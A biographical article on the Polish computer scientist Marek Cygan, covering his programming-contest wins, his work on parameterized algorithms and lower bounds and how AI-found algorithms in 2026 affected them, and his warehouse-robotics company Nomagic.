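# Marek Cygan: programming champion, algorithms researcher and co-founder of Nomagic

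## From programming contests to a professorship in Warsaw

Marek Cygan is a Polish computer scientist and a university professor in the Faculty of Mathematics, Informatics and Mechanics at the University of Warsaw. As a student, he won Google Code Jam, a programming contest for individuals, in 2005, and two years later he and two teammates won the world championship for university teams. For many years he worked on the theory of algorithms, mostly on problems with no known fast exact method. That work led to a grant from the European Research Council (ERC) and a widely used textbook that he co-wrote. He then switched to machine learning and in 2017 co-founded Nomagic, which builds warehouse robots, according to *Marek Cygan*, a speaker profile from the Polish technology conference Infoshare. He also leads the university's robot learning group, according to *dr hab. Marek Cygan*, a profile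 from the Polish state research institute NASK.

### Code Jam, the ICPC and TopCoder

In a programming contest, entrants receive short, precisely worded problems and write a program for each. The organisers run every program on hidden test data, and a program that is correct but too slow fails, so most of the difficulty is in finding a good algorithm. In Science in Poland's *Jakub Pachocki of UW triumphs in Google programming competition* (2012), Pachocki, a later Warsaw student who won Code Jam that year, compared the contests to mathematics and logic puzzles and said they had little in common with building a website.

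Cygan won the third Code Jam that Google held. Google (2005) counted 14,500 registrants, more than double the number in earlier years. Five hundred got through the qualification round, and Google flew the best hundred to its headquarters in Mountain View, California, for the final. On 23 September 2005 it announced that Cygan had won the $10,000 first prize, ahead of Erik-Jan Krijgsman of the University of Twente and Petr Mitrichev of Moscow State University. British Poles' *The Polish programming champion left job in Google to teach in Poland* overstates the field as "tens of thousands of competitors" and contains other errors.

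The International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) is for teams of three students from the same university. In Cygan's day it was called the ACM ICPC, after the Association for Computing Machinery, the American society that hosted it. Each team shares one computer for five hours, and the team that solves the most problems wins. Ties go to the team with the lowest total time, which is the sum of the minutes each solved problem took, plus twenty for every rejected attempt at it. In a University of Warsaw brochure (2014), Andrzej Gąsienica-Samek, who won the contest with Warsaw in 2003, contrasted it with volleyball because the teams don't play against each other. The coach Jan Madey also spoke there of the "physical and psychological effort" of staying in top form for five hours.

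According to ICPC's *The 2007 World Champions*, 6,099 teams from 1,756 universities in 82 countries entered the 2007 championship, the 31st, and 88 reached the final. (ACM's press release (2007) gave 1,765 universities; two digits were probably swapped in one of the sources.) ERCIM News reported that 31 of the finalists came from Asia and the South Pacific, 25 from North America and 20 from Europe. The contest took place on 15 March 2007 at the Hilton Tokyo Bay in Urayasu, just outside Tokyo, according to CPHOF, an online archive of contest results. ERCIM News gave the location as IBM's Tokyo Research Lab, but the lab was one of the event's hosts.

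Warsaw's team consisted of Cygan, Marcin Pilipczuk and Filip Wolski, with Madey as coach and Krzysztof Diks as co-coach. They solved eight of the ten problems, and Tsinghua University in Beijing solved seven. Eleven teams solved six each and were ranked by time, while three finalists solved none. Warsaw won despite a worse total time than Tsinghua, 1,405 minutes against 1,200, because time counts only between teams with equal scores. Stuart Feldman, then ACM's president, said that each of the top 15 teams had performed above the level that was enough to win ten years before.

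It was Warsaw's second title, after 2003. PoLAND of IT masters, a Polish site that promotes the country's programmers, describes Cygan as the leader of the 2007 team. The following season his team beat another strong Warsaw team in the Central European regional, but it did not win the world title again. Wolski, who had been a first-year student at the time of the Tokyo final, then gave up contests. Pilipczuk, who had competed in the two finals the rules allowed, stopped as well. He explained in PoLAND of IT masters' *Hall of Fame of ICPC World Champions* that the preparation had come to resemble professional sport, and that the sprint format of the other contests left no room for the harder problems he now preferred.

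Cygan kept competing a little longer. On 4 June 2009, at the Mirage hotel in Las Vegas, he came third in the algorithm event of the TopCoder Open, an individual championship run by an American company. CPHOF lists him second in his semifinal with 590 points, far behind the 1,215 scored by "Petr", the handle of Mitrichev, who had come third at Code Jam. In the final Cygan scored 579 against the winner's 785, and Mitrichev came fourth with 290. British Poles calls this result "recent", although Cygan was a doctoral student at the time.

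### How Madey and Diks found their teams

Warsaw's students first entered the ICPC only twelve years before the Tokyo final, almost by accident. Madey, a software engineer and a professor at the university, had taught gifted schoolchildren since 1983 through the Polish Children's Fund, a charity that runs science camps. In the autumn of 1994, news of a regional round in Ghent reached Warsaw by e-mail. There was practically no time to prepare, so Madey wrote to his former pupils from the Fund, and three volunteered. They won the round and finished somewhere between 11th and 18th at the 1995 final in Nashville, according to PoLAND of IT masters' *Hall of Fame of ICPC*.

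Madey concluded that a more systematic approach could achieve much more. A national contest for university students began the next year. The school contests he had organised had meanwhile become the Polish Olympiad in Informatics, and he recommended Diks, a former student of his, for its main committee, which Diks soon chaired. The two men could now find talented students at the olympiad, train them at the Fund's camps and, in most cases, welcome them to their own faculty. From 1998, Diks trained the teams, while Madey raised the money, arranged the travel and publicised the results. Former finalists came back as trainers, and each new generation practised against them.

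Both of Cygan's teammates came through this system. Pilipczuk held a scholarship from the Fund and met Madey and Diks there, and Wolski attended their workshops. A scheme that picked only the winners of the informatics olympiad would have missed Pilipczuk, whose medals were in mathematics. He never placed higher than fifth in the informatics olympiad and so never made Poland's international team.

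The results came in roughly the order one would expect if the training worked: bronze in 1998, silver in 2001, gold in 2003 and 2007, and second place in 2012 and 2017. But it is hard to separate the effect of training from that of selection. According to the same site, the number of candidates per place in computer science rose from 3 to 40 after the 2003 victory. The site exists to promote Polish programmers, but even if the figure is inflated, a university that attracts most of a country's best young programmers will do well with ordinary coaching. Its teams will also have to compete with each other. The champions of 2003 and 2007 said the hardest part of winning was getting past their colleagues from Warsaw, which they did not always manage to do.

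Cygan began helping other contestants early in his career. *XV Olimpiada Informatyczna*, the official book of the 2007/2008 olympiad (Cwalina, Czech et al., 2008), credits him with writing some of its programs, and after his doctorate he helped prepare Warsaw's students for the ICPC. The university has continued to produce strong teams. In February 2026, Warsaw won silver at the European championship and qualified for that year's World Finals in Dubai (University of Warsaw, 2026).

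### Internships, a job at ADB and the decision to stay

Cygan did internships at the chipmaker Nvidia and at Google in his third and fourth years as a student. He told British Poles that winning a contest improves the odds of getting an internship but doesn't guarantee a job, because companies test winners again to make sure the victory wasn't a fluke. Pilipczuk also interned at both companies, spending three months at Nvidia in California and four at Google in Zurich, and then turned down a job offer.

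British Poles headlined its profile of Cygan with his leaving a job at Google and opened it with his stepping away from a "career at American Google", but the rest of the article describes no such job. Cygan describes the internships and then a job offer in the United States, which he declined, from an employer he does not name. A student placement and a declined offer are not a career at Google, so the headline is unreliable.

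At the start of his doctoral studies, Cygan joined ADB, a company from Zielona Góra in western Poland that makes television set-top boxes, mainly for foreign markets. ADB had opened a research and development department in Warsaw. After a year he had to choose between industry and the university, and he chose the university.

Cygan said he stayed in Poland because he could not imagine his future children growing up in a different culture. "I am very used to our ..." he said. Pilipczuk, who made the same choice at the same age, later partly regretted it and said that a doctorate in another country would have broadened his horizons. Cygan gained some of that breadth afterwards through research posts abroad.

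### Degrees and ranks

Polish academic careers have more stages than British or American ones, and much of the confusion about Cygan's position arises because English translations do not clearly distinguish them.

Within about a year of winning in Tokyo, Cygan and Pilipczuk were doing research together. They wrote a joint master's thesis in computer science under Łukasz Kowalik, which Pilipczuk's curriculum vitae dates to 2008, and Cygan probably received his degree that year. The thesis gave new algorithms for graph bandwidth. A graph is a set of points, some joined by lines, and the task is to number the points so that the largest gap between the numbers of two joined points is as small as possible. In July 2008 their paper on the same problem won the best student paper award at an international workshop on graph theory in computer science, and in December the thesis won first prize in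 a national competition for master's theses.

Cygan then earned his doctorate (*doktor*, or dr), which he seems to have received around 2012. The university still described him as a doctoral student at the time of the TopCoder final in June 2009. In June 2012 he, Pilipczuk and Pilipczuk's brother Michał won another student paper award at the same workshop, though this is weak evidence that any one of them was still a student. By that August the Polish Press Agency was describing Cygan as an employee of the university, and Pilipczuk received his own doctorate in 2012. Cygan and Pilipczuk also shared the Witold Lipski Award, a Polish prize for outstanding young computer scientists. During these years Cygan held scholarships from the science ministry, the Foundation for Polish Science and the National Science Centre, according to the University of Warsaw's announcement of his ERC grant.

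He held postdoctoral positions at the University of Maryland and at IDSIA, an artificial intelligence institute in Lugano, Switzerland, then returned to Warsaw's Institute of Informatics. His title was still "doctor" when he received the ERC grant.

According to British Poles, Cygan was 33 when he earned his habilitation (*doktor habilitowany*, or dr hab.), a degree above the doctorate awarded for a body of independent research. He had it by the summer of 2019. The University of Warsaw lists "dr hab. Marek Cygan" as the supervisor of Michał Włodarczyk, who defended a thesis on approximation algorithms on 2 July that year.

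Polish academic degrees are separate from university posts. A researcher with a doctorate, or even a habilitation, may work as an *adiunkt*, usually translated as assistant professor. *Profesor uczelni*, university professor, is a higher post, which the university itself fills. The state confers the separate title of professor, and its holders write "prof. dr hab." before their names. The University of Warsaw's *Kandydatury do nagród Rektora UW dla nauczycieli akademickich w roku 2025* (2025), which lists the faculty's nominations for the rector's awards, shows how loosely degrees and posts are connected. The mathematician Joachim Jelisiejew got his habilitation in 2023 and became a university professor a year later. Piotr Kucharski got his in 2025 and was still an *adiunkt*. Waldemar Pompe, who works on the teaching side, became a university professor with only a doctorate.

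British Poles calls Cygan both a university professor and an assistant professor, probably because the second description comes from an older biography. He was a university professor by 30 March 2023, when the University of Warsaw (2023) appointed "dr hab. Marek Cygan, prof. ucz" to supervise another doctorate, and the 2025 nominations give him the same rank. A University of Warsaw staff page translates the post as "associate professor", which would give an American reader a more accurate idea of it than the "professor" in NASK's profile. The nominations list several of his colleagues as "prof. dr hab." but Cygan as "dr hab.", so he did not have the state title of professor as of 2025.

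## Research on hard problems, and what the discoveries of 2026 changed

Most of Cygan's research is about NP-hard problems, which are at least as hard as every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. No known algorithm solves any NP-hard problem in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the input. Some of his papers give faster algorithms for such problems. Others argue that much faster algorithms don't exist, and many of those arguments relied on unproved assumptions that AI systems refuted in October 2026.

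### Fixed-parameter algorithms

A vertex cover of a graph is a set of points (vertices) that includes at least one end of every line (edge). Suppose we want to know whether a graph with 1,000 vertices has a vertex cover of ten. There are about $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ sets of ten vertices, far too many to try. A faster algorithm picks any edge that the vertices chosen so far don't touch. At least one of that edge's two ends must be in the cover, so the algorithm tries each end in turn, then does the same with the next uncovered edge. Each branch of the search stops after at most ten choices, so there are at most $2^{10} = 1,024$ branches, and each one takes little work.

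This method takes time $2^k n^{O(1)}$ on a graph of $n$ vertices with a budget of $k$ vertices (Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT $\neq$ W[1]*). The term $n^{O(1)}$ is a polynomial in $n$, so the running time is exponential only in $k$. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable (FPT) if an algorithm solves it in time $f(k) \cdot n^{O(1)}$ for some function $f$ of the parameter $k$. The function matters a great deal in practice, since $2^k$ is already about $10^{30}$ at $k = 100$.

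The parameter can be something other than the size of the solution, such as treewidth, which measures how close a graph is to being a tree. Its definition uses overlapping groups of vertices, called "bags", that cover the graph and are arranged in a tree. Both ends of every edge must appear together in some bag, and the bags containing any one vertex must form a connected part of the tree. The treewidth is one less than the size of the largest bag, in the arrangement that makes the largest bag as small as possible. A tree with at least one edge has treewidth 1, while a graph of $n$ vertices that are all joined to each other has treewidth $n - 1$. When the treewidth is small, an algorithm can work through the tree bag by bag, keeping a table of partial solutions that only has to record what happens inside the current bag.

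### Cut and Count

The tables stay small when a problem has only local conditions, as in Vertex Cover, where the algorithm has to remember only which vertices in the bag it has chosen. Connectivity is harder to track. In the Steiner Tree problem, the aim is to connect certain vertices, called terminals, using as few other vertices as possible. Two chosen vertices in a bag may already be connected through the part of the graph the algorithm has processed, so older algorithms stored every possible grouping of the chosen vertices. This took $t^{O(t)} n^{O(1)}$ time for treewidth $t$, and many researchers suspected that nothing much better was possible.

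*Solving Connectivity Problems Parameterized by Treewidth in Single Exponential Time*, presented at the FOCS conference in 2011, introduced a better technique called Cut and Count, which solves Steiner Tree in time $3^t n^{O(1)}$. Cygan wrote the paper with Jesper Nederlof, Johan van Rooij, Jakub Onufry Wojtaszczyk, Michał Pilipczuk and Marcin Pilipczuk, his former ICPC team-mate.

The algorithm first drops the requirement that the solution be connected, so it considers every set $X$ of the right size that contains all the terminals. It then considers the "consistent cuts" of $X$, which are the ways to split $X$ into a left and a right side with no edge between them, keeping one particular terminal on the left. If $X$ is connected, the only such cut puts everything on the left. If $X$ has $c$ separate pieces, each piece must stay whole, and every piece except the one with the fixed terminal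 can go on either side, so there are $2^{c-1}$ cuts.

The algorithm counts all pairs of a set and a consistent cut, but keeps only whether the total is odd or even. A connected set adds one to the total, while a disconnected set adds 2, 4, 8 or a higher power of two, which doesn't change whether the total is odd or even. The total is therefore odd exactly when the number of connected solutions is odd, and the algorithm never has to check whether any particular set is connected.

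A graph with two solutions, or any other even number, would still look as if it had none. The isolation lemma, which Ketan Mulmuley, Umesh Vazirani and Vijay Vazirani proved in 1987, solves this problem. The algorithm gives each vertex a random whole-number weight from 1 to $2n$. If there are any solutions, then with probability at least one half exactly one of them has the lowest total weight. The algorithm counts the solutions at each total weight separately, so in that case the count at the lowest weight is odd. An odd count always means that a solution exists. A run that finds only even counts may have missed one, but the chance of missing it in all of twenty independent runs is below one in a million.

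The base is 3 because the table records whether each vertex in a bag is on the left, on the right or not in $X$. A bag of 20 vertices has about 3.5 billion combinations, whereas storing every choice of vertices with every way of grouping them could take about $4.7 \times 10^{14}$ entries. In 2012 Cygan, Nederlof, Hans Bodlaender and Stefan Kratsch showed how to avoid randomness, but their method has a larger base.

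Researchers still build on the technique. In *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times*, Gaspers (2026) used a Cut and Count algorithm for Connected Feedback Vertex Set, the problem of finding a connected set of vertices whose removal destroys every cycle. His algorithm runs in time $1.8^n$, up to a polynomial factor, compared with $1.9526^n$ for a standard combination of older methods.

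### The textbook and the ERC grant

Cut and Count is one of the techniques in *Parameterized Algorithms* (Springer, 2015), which Cygan wrote with Fedor Fomin, Łukasz Kowalik, Daniel Lokshtanov, Dániel Marx, Marcin Pilipczuk, Michał Pilipczuk and Saket Saurabh. The book starts with basic methods, such as branching and shrinking an instance before solving it, then covers treewidth, algebraic techniques and lower bounds. Of its fifteen chapters, the events of 2026 most affected the one on lower bounds from the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

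Cygan's ERC Starting Grant of €1,417,625 funded TOTAL ("Technology transfer between modern algorithmic paradigms"), a project that began in 2016. It aimed to share methods between branches of algorithms research that had developed separately, such as parameterized algorithms and approximation algorithms, which run quickly but only guarantee a solution within some factor of the best. In 2017, while the grant was running, he and his co-authors published papers on approximating Clique and Dominating Set and on the Knapsack problem.

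### ETH and SETH, and how they fell

A 3-SAT formula is a list of conditions on $n$ true-or-false variables. Each condition names up to three variables and is met if at least one of them has the stated value. The task is to decide whether some assignment meets all the conditions. Trying every assignment takes $2^n$ steps. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which was that for some constant $c > 0$ every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time $2^{cn}$. In $k$-SAT, a condition may name up to $k$ variables. The strong form of ETH, called SETH, was that for every $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a $k$ for which no algorithm solves $k$-SAT in time $2^{(1-\varepsilon)n}$.

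Researchers applied these assumptions to other problems using reductions, which translate one problem into another. If a reduction turns a 3-SAT formula with $n$ variables into a graph with about $n$ vertices, a fast enough algorithm for the graph problem would also solve 3-SAT faster than ETH allowed. So anyone who believed ETH had to conclude that no such graph algorithm existed.

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced an algorithm, found by its AI, that refutes both hypotheses. For every fixed $k$, it counts the satisfying assignments of a $k$-SAT formula in time $2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$, up to a polynomial factor, according to Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026). The exponent grows more slowly than $n$, so it eventually drops below $cn$ for any positive constant $c$. An internal Claude model had found a similar algorithm on 16 October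 with no human input, according to Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). Both results have proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. A month later Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an 18-page elementary proof, according to Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026).

None of this makes real formulas easier to solve. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider worked out from OpenAI's parameters that even the fastest version of its algorithm is plain exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, and no computer could store a larger input.

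The change is large for theory, as Vertex Cover shows. ETH had ruled out any algorithm that runs in time $2^{o(k)} n^{O(1)}$, where the exponent grows more slowly than $k$, but one now exists. A standard preprocessing step shrinks any Vertex Cover instance to at most $2k$ vertices. *Subexponential-Time Exact-One Hitting Set* (Chen, Jiang and Zhu, 2026) gives an encoding that expresses the limit on the number of chosen vertices with only $O(k)$ extra variables. The whole problem then becomes a 3-SAT formula with $O(k)$ variables, which the new algorithms solve in time $2^{o(k)}$, although branching is still the method to use for a graph with ten vertices.

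Researchers disagree about how much of the field's work on lower bounds has survived. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) cite a *WIRED* headline that called decades of research "irrelevant", but argue that most of the bounds need only slightly smaller exponents. They propose going back to the Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH), which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt stated in 1990, nine years before ETH. Under SH, no algorithm can solve satisfiability on inputs of length $L$ in time $2^{L^{1-\varepsilon}}$ for any $\varepsilon > 0$. The new algorithms don't contradict SH, which still rules out an exponent of, say, $k^{0.99}$ for Vertex Cover.

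That rescue depends on the new assumption, SH. *Inapproximability of Euclidean Steiner Tree* (2026), which uses an equivalent form of SH, notes that theorists disagree about whether the assumption is reasonable. Even Brunner and colleagues suggest fallbacks in case SH fails too.

### What is left of Cygan's lower bounds

Cut and Count needs no assumption, so it still works. The same paper also claimed that, under SETH, the base of the exponent could not be lowered for several of the problems, and that claim has lost its support. This doesn't provide a better base, because the proof showed only that a better algorithm for those problems would give a better one for SAT, not the reverse.

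Sometimes a reduction works in both directions. In *On Problems as Hard as CNF-SAT*, Cygan, Dell and colleagues (2011) studied Hitting Set, the problem of picking as few of $n$ elements as possible so that every set in a given family contains at least one of them. They proved that SETH is equivalent to the matching statement about Hitting Set with sets of bounded size, and did the same for Set Splitting and some variants of satisfiability. They also showed that the best possible growth rates of all these problems become equal as the size bound $k$ increases.

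They presented this theorem as evidence of hardness, but now that $k$-SAT has a subexponential algorithm for every fixed $k$, it gives faster algorithms. The common growth rate is now zero, and raising $k$ can only make a problem harder, so Hitting Set can be solved in time $2^{\varepsilon n}$ for any fixed set size and any $\varepsilon > 0$. The paper doesn't state this consequence, but it follows directly.

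It does not extend to sets of unlimited size. The paper also includes the corresponding hypothesis for satisfiability, which allows conditions of any length. That hypothesis is still open, according to Brunner and colleagues. Cygan and his co-authors could not build on it at the time because they had no way to thin out formulas with very long conditions.

The same paper's results on Steiner Tree, Connected Vertex Cover, Set Partitioning and Subset Sum assume that Set Cover is hard, rather than assuming SETH. In Set Cover, the task is to choose a given number of sets that together contain all $n$ elements. Cygan and his co-authors conjectured that SETH implied this assumption but could not prove it. As partial support, they proved that under a parity version of SETH it is hard to tell whether the number of set covers is odd or even. OpenAI's algorithm counts solutions exactly, so it also refutes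 the parity version and removes that support. Gaspers includes Set Cover with sets of bounded size among the problems that now have subexponential algorithms. If these algorithms are subexponential in the number of elements, the assumption itself is false.

Not all four problems have necessarily become easier. Fortnow points out that the refutation gives nothing new for Subset Sum, because translating it into 3-SAT creates too many variables. The effect on connectivity problems is less clear. Gaspers knew of no subexponential algorithm for the ones he studied, which include Connected Dominating Set, but Chen and colleagues list a manuscript from 29 October on that subject. Such an algorithm is plausible because Cut and Count turns connectivity questions into counting questions, which the new algorithms handle well.

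*Tight Lower Bounds on Graph Embedding Problems* (2017) was affected more. Its main result concerns graph homomorphisms, which map the vertices of a graph $G$ to those of a graph $H$ so that adjacent vertices stay adjacent. If $G$ has $g$ vertices and $H$ has $h$, there are $h^g$ maps to try. Assuming ETH, Cygan and six co-authors proved that no algorithm could determine whether a homomorphism exists in $h^{o(g)}$ time, which would make exhaustive search essentially optimal. One of the six, Jakub Pachocki, won Code Jam in 2012 and later became chief scientist of OpenAI, whose AI refuted ETH.

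With $n$ vertices in the two graphs together, the old bound ruled out time $2^{o(n \log n)}$. Brunner and colleagues calculate that SH rules out only $2^{O(n^{1-\varepsilon})}$. This loses the logarithm, which was the main point of the 2017 result, so an algorithm in time $2^{O(n)}$ would contradict ETH but not SH. Improving on exhaustive search by that much would still mean another breakthrough on 3-SAT. By the blow-up that Brunner and colleagues list for the reduction, such an algorithm would solve 3-SAT in time $2^{O(s/\log s)}$ on formulas with $s$ variables and clauses, which is faster than OpenAI's algorithm.

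In *From Gap-ETH to FPT-Inapproximability* (2017), Cygan and six co-authors showed that, if the Gap-ETH hypothesis holds, parameterized algorithms cannot even find good approximate solutions to Clique or Dominating Set. Clique asks for a large set of vertices that are all adjacent to each other, and Dominating Set asks for a small set of vertices such that every other vertex is adjacent to one of them. For Dominating Set, the hypothesis rules out any FPT algorithm that guarantees a solution whose size is bounded by a function of the optimum, however fast-growing.

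They assumed Gap-ETH, which says that it takes exponential time even to tell satisfiable 3-SAT formulas from those in which every assignment breaks at least a fixed fraction of the conditions. An algorithm that decides satisfiability can also tell these apart, so refuting ETH also refuted Gap-ETH. But in 2018 Karthik C. S., Bundit Laekhanukar and Pasin Manurangsi had already proved the Dominating Set result from a different assumption, FPT ≠ W[1], which says roughly that finding a clique of size $k$ is not fixed-parameter tractable. The refutations do not disprove that assumption, and Molter uses it to recover several other bounds. In 2021 Bingkai Lin proved that the same assumption rules out approximating Clique within any constant factor, a weaker result than the 2017 paper had derived.

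### Knapsack and (min,+)-convolution

Cygan also worked on problems that computers can already solve in polynomial time, asking whether an $n^2$ algorithm can be improved to, say, $n^{1.9}$. In *On problems equivalent to (min,+)-convolution* (2017), Cygan, Mucha and colleagues studied one such problem. The input is two lists of $n$ numbers, $a$ and $b$, and the output is a list $c$ in which $c_k$ is the smallest value of $a_i + b_j$ with $i + j = k$. If $a_i$ is the cost of making $i$ units in one factory and $b_j$ is the cost of making $j$ units in another, $c_k$ is the cheapest way to make $k$ units in total.

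The obvious method takes about $n^2$ steps, and nobody had found one that took $n^{2-\varepsilon}$ for any constant $\varepsilon > 0$. The paper proposed, as a hardness assumption in its own right, that no such algorithm exists. It proved that convolution and several other problems, including versions of Knapsack (the problem of packing the most valuable items within a weight limit), either all have algorithms with this kind of speedup or none do.

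In October 2026, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) presented an algorithm, discovered by Claude, that broke the barrier by speeding up a large family of problems. One is the (min,+)-product of two $n \times n$ matrices, an operation like ordinary matrix multiplication but with addition in place of multiplication and the minimum in place of the sum. The textbook method takes $n^3$ steps, and the new algorithm takes $O(n^{2.9995})$.

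A short calculation carries this over to convolution. Cut the list $a$ into $\sqrt{n}$ blocks of length $\sqrt{n}$ and make each block a column of a square matrix. Write the list $b$ as a tall matrix whose rows are its successive windows of length $\sqrt{n}$, each in reverse order. The (min,+)-product of the tall matrix and the square one contains the best sum for every block at every shift. Taking the minimum over the blocks then gives $c$ in about $n^{1.5}$ further steps. The tall matrix splits into about $\sqrt{n}$ square ones of side $\sqrt{n}$, so the total time is about

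$$\sqrt{n} \cdot (\sqrt{n})^{2.9995} = n^{0.5 + 1.49975} = n^{1.99975}.$$

This exponent follows from the matrix result, and better ones are available. Alman and Vassilevska Williams also have a randomised algorithm for the matrix product with exponent 2.998, which gives 1.999 by the same calculation. The practical gain is tiny either way. For a list of a million numbers, $n^2$ and $n^{1.99975}$ differ by about a third of one percent, before counting the overhead of a much more complicated algorithm.

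The hardness assumption proposed in 2017 lasted less than ten years, but its reductions are still useful. Alman and Vassilevska Williams stress that when one problem reduces to another, a faster algorithm for the second also gives a faster one for the first. They use the reduction by Cygan and his co-authors to get a faster algorithm for Knapsack. Others have extended the speed-up to versions of Knapsack with several copies of each item, in *Bounded Knapsack in Truly Subquadratic Time* (2026), and to approximate solutions, in *A Note on Truly Subquadratic Time FPTAS for Knapsack* (2026).

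## The move to machine learning, Nomagic and IDEAS NCBR

Cygan's move to machine learning began with another contest. In the winter of 2015–16 he competed for deepsense.io, a Warsaw company later renamed deepsense.ai, on Kaggle, a website that scores teams' models on hidden test data. The task was to recognise individual North Atlantic right whales in aerial photographs. Cygan's team, which also included Robert Bogucki, Maciej Klimek, Jan Kanty Milczek and Marcin Mucha, won. Mucha later worked with him on (min,+)-convolution.

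Their method, published in *Applying deep learning to right whale photo identification* (2019), used several neural networks in sequence. The early ones found the whale's head, then rotated and cropped the picture so that every whale appeared in the same position. The last network identified the correct whale among 447 in 87% of cases, although the team had only about ten training photographs per whale.

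He moved from algorithms to machine learning gradually. His ERC project on algorithms started in 2016, and dblp, an online bibliography of computer science, lists new conference papers by him on the subject until 2021. His first robotics paper on dblp dates from February 2018, and all his new papers from 2023 on are about machine learning. In May 2018 Infoshare wrote that he had switched "in recent years", without giving a reason.

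### A company built around grasping

Cygan founded Nomagic in 2017 with Kacper Nowicki, who became chief executive, and Tristan d'Orgeval. Cygan was chief technology officer, according to The Robot Report, a trade publication. The company makes picking robots, which take single items out of a bin and place them somewhere else, usually in a customer's order.

The 2018 paper, *Improved GQ-CNN*, describes what the founders were working on. Maciej Jaśkowski was the first of its ten authors, who also included Nowicki, Cygan and Klimek from the whale team. They started from a network that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, had trained on millions of simulated grasps. The network receives a depth image, in which each pixel records a distance from the camera, and a proposed position for a two-fingered gripper. It predicts whether the grasp will hold.

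A new architecture raised the network's accuracy from 92.2% to 95.8% when the test images could show objects that had also appeared in training, but only from 85.9% to 88.0% when every test object was new. The improved network still made almost three times as many mistakes on unfamiliar objects (12% against 4.2%), and a warehouse that keeps adding products will always have some.

### From camera image to packed item

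A pick begins when the warehouse's storage system brings a bin to the robot. At the Swiss online shop Brack, for example, Nomagic's robots work with AutoStore, a dense grid of stacked bins that small vehicles fetch from above. A camera photographs the contents, and the software has to detect where one item ends and the next begins. Transparent bags, shiny wrapping and identical boxes lying edge to edge make this difficult.

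In an undated essay on Nomagic's website, Cygan writes that robots use computer vision to work out an item's properties and how best to hold it. A suction cup usually needs a smooth, airtight spot close to the item's centre of mass. The same cup can fail on a net of oranges or lift a book by its cover, one reason Cygan thinks robots need highly specialised grippers. The European Investment Bank (EIB, 2024) describes Nomagic's product as AI software that lets standard robot arms handle varied goods without instructions for each product.

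After lifting, the robot has to check that it is holding exactly one item. Picking systems commonly do this by weighing the item, measuring the air pressure in the suction line or taking another picture. If the grasp failed, the robot can try a different one, and if it is still stuck, it calls a person.

Those calls largely determine whether a robot is worth buying. Markus Wulfmeier, Nomagic's chief scientist, said in *Nomagic's new AI lab headed by former Google DeepMind researcher claims success* (Kahn, 2026) that current training methods can reach about 80% accuracy on a fairly wide range of tasks, which is basically useless in a warehouse. If a robot needs help even once an hour, he said, the economics often collapse. Nomagic advertises up to 500 picks an hour. At that speed, a robot that succeeds 80% of the time fails 100 times an hour. If each failure needed a person, the robot would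 have to succeed more than 99.8% of the time to need help less than once an hour.

The last fraction of a percent is hard because it consists of many rare situations, each with few examples to learn from. Some problems are specific to one kind of product. For example, Nomagic won an industry award in 2026 for a robot that handles two-piece shoeboxes without the lids falling off.

### Vision-language-action models

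In 2026 Nomagic began using a vision-language-action (VLA) model with paying customers. A VLA model takes camera images and a written instruction and produces the robot's movements directly, replacing the separate steps of finding items, scoring grasps and planning a path. On 12 May, Nomagic (2026) announced the first deployment, at Brack's parent company, Brack.Alltron.

The company uses the model mainly in the situations where its robots used to get stuck most often. At the Web Summit conference that month, Nowicki showed a robot working an oversized item into a bin, according to Web Summit's *Nomagic.AI CEO and Co-Founder, Kacper Nowicki, Announces New Breakthrough in Physical AI*. By July, Nomagic said the model had roughly halved the rate of interventions caused by the robot. Brack.Alltron's owner, Roland Brack, said the robots could now run "autonomous shifts through nights and Sundays".

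The halving is a company figure, and Kahn gives no starting rate. A drop from two calls an hour to one would leave the robot barely useful, while a drop from one call a day to one every two days would matter much less. Nomagic concedes that the model does not succeed 99.9% of the time on its own. The company's older software acts as a "harness" that catches the model's errors and enforces safety rules, so the reliability customers see comes from both.

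Nomagic's main advantage over a pure research laboratory is its data. Many robotics groups train in simulation or on recordings of people steering robots by remote control, while Nomagic trains on data from its robots at work, including a collection of rare cases that it calls the "Library of Chaos" (Nomagic (2026)). The data cost little extra because customers already pay for the picks. But they come from a narrow set of jobs, and success at picking boxes is weak evidence that the same model could learn, say, to load a dishwasher.

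### Money and customers

Nomagic raised $8.6 million in a seed round that closed in February 2020, led by the Californian fund Khosla Ventures, and $22 million in 2022 from Khosla, Almaz Capital, the EIB and others, according to The Robot Report.

In February 2025 Nomagic announced another $44 million (€41.9 million) in funding. The venture capital arm of the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development led the round, and Khosla and Almaz invested again (Mirbabaeva, *EBRD invests in Polish-based robotics company Nomagic*). The total includes debt that the EIB had already agreed to provide (Nomagic, 2025). If that debt was the whole €8 million loan of 2024, the new money came to about $36 million. Cogito Capital Partners led a further $10 million round in January 2026, which brought the company's total funding above $84 million (Nomagic).

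Nomagic's named customers in 2025 included the fashion retailer Asos, the online pharmacy Apo.com, the electronics seller Komplett and the logistics companies Arvato and Fiege. It also works for the fashion platform Zalando, where it says its robots make two million successful picks a month. A robot working day and night at 500 picks an hour would make 360,000 in a 30-day month, so Nomagic would need at least six robots to reach the Zalando figure, and probably many more, since few machines run at top speed all the time.

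Nomagic claims its robots can handle over 95% of item types, a figure The Robot Report repeats. This is the share of a warehouse's range that the robots can attempt, not how often they succeed. Nomagic also reported that its contracted annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its signed subscriptions, grew by 220% in 2024, more than tripling. The company did not give the starting amount, and a small company can triple its revenue with a few contracts.

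### Is Cygan still chief technology officer?

Nomagic called Cygan its CTO in February 2025, and he signed his essay with that title. His position in 2026 is less clear. In April, Nomagic created the post of chief scientist for Wulfmeier, who had worked on Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics models, and put him in charge of research on VLA models. The announcement does not mention Cygan.

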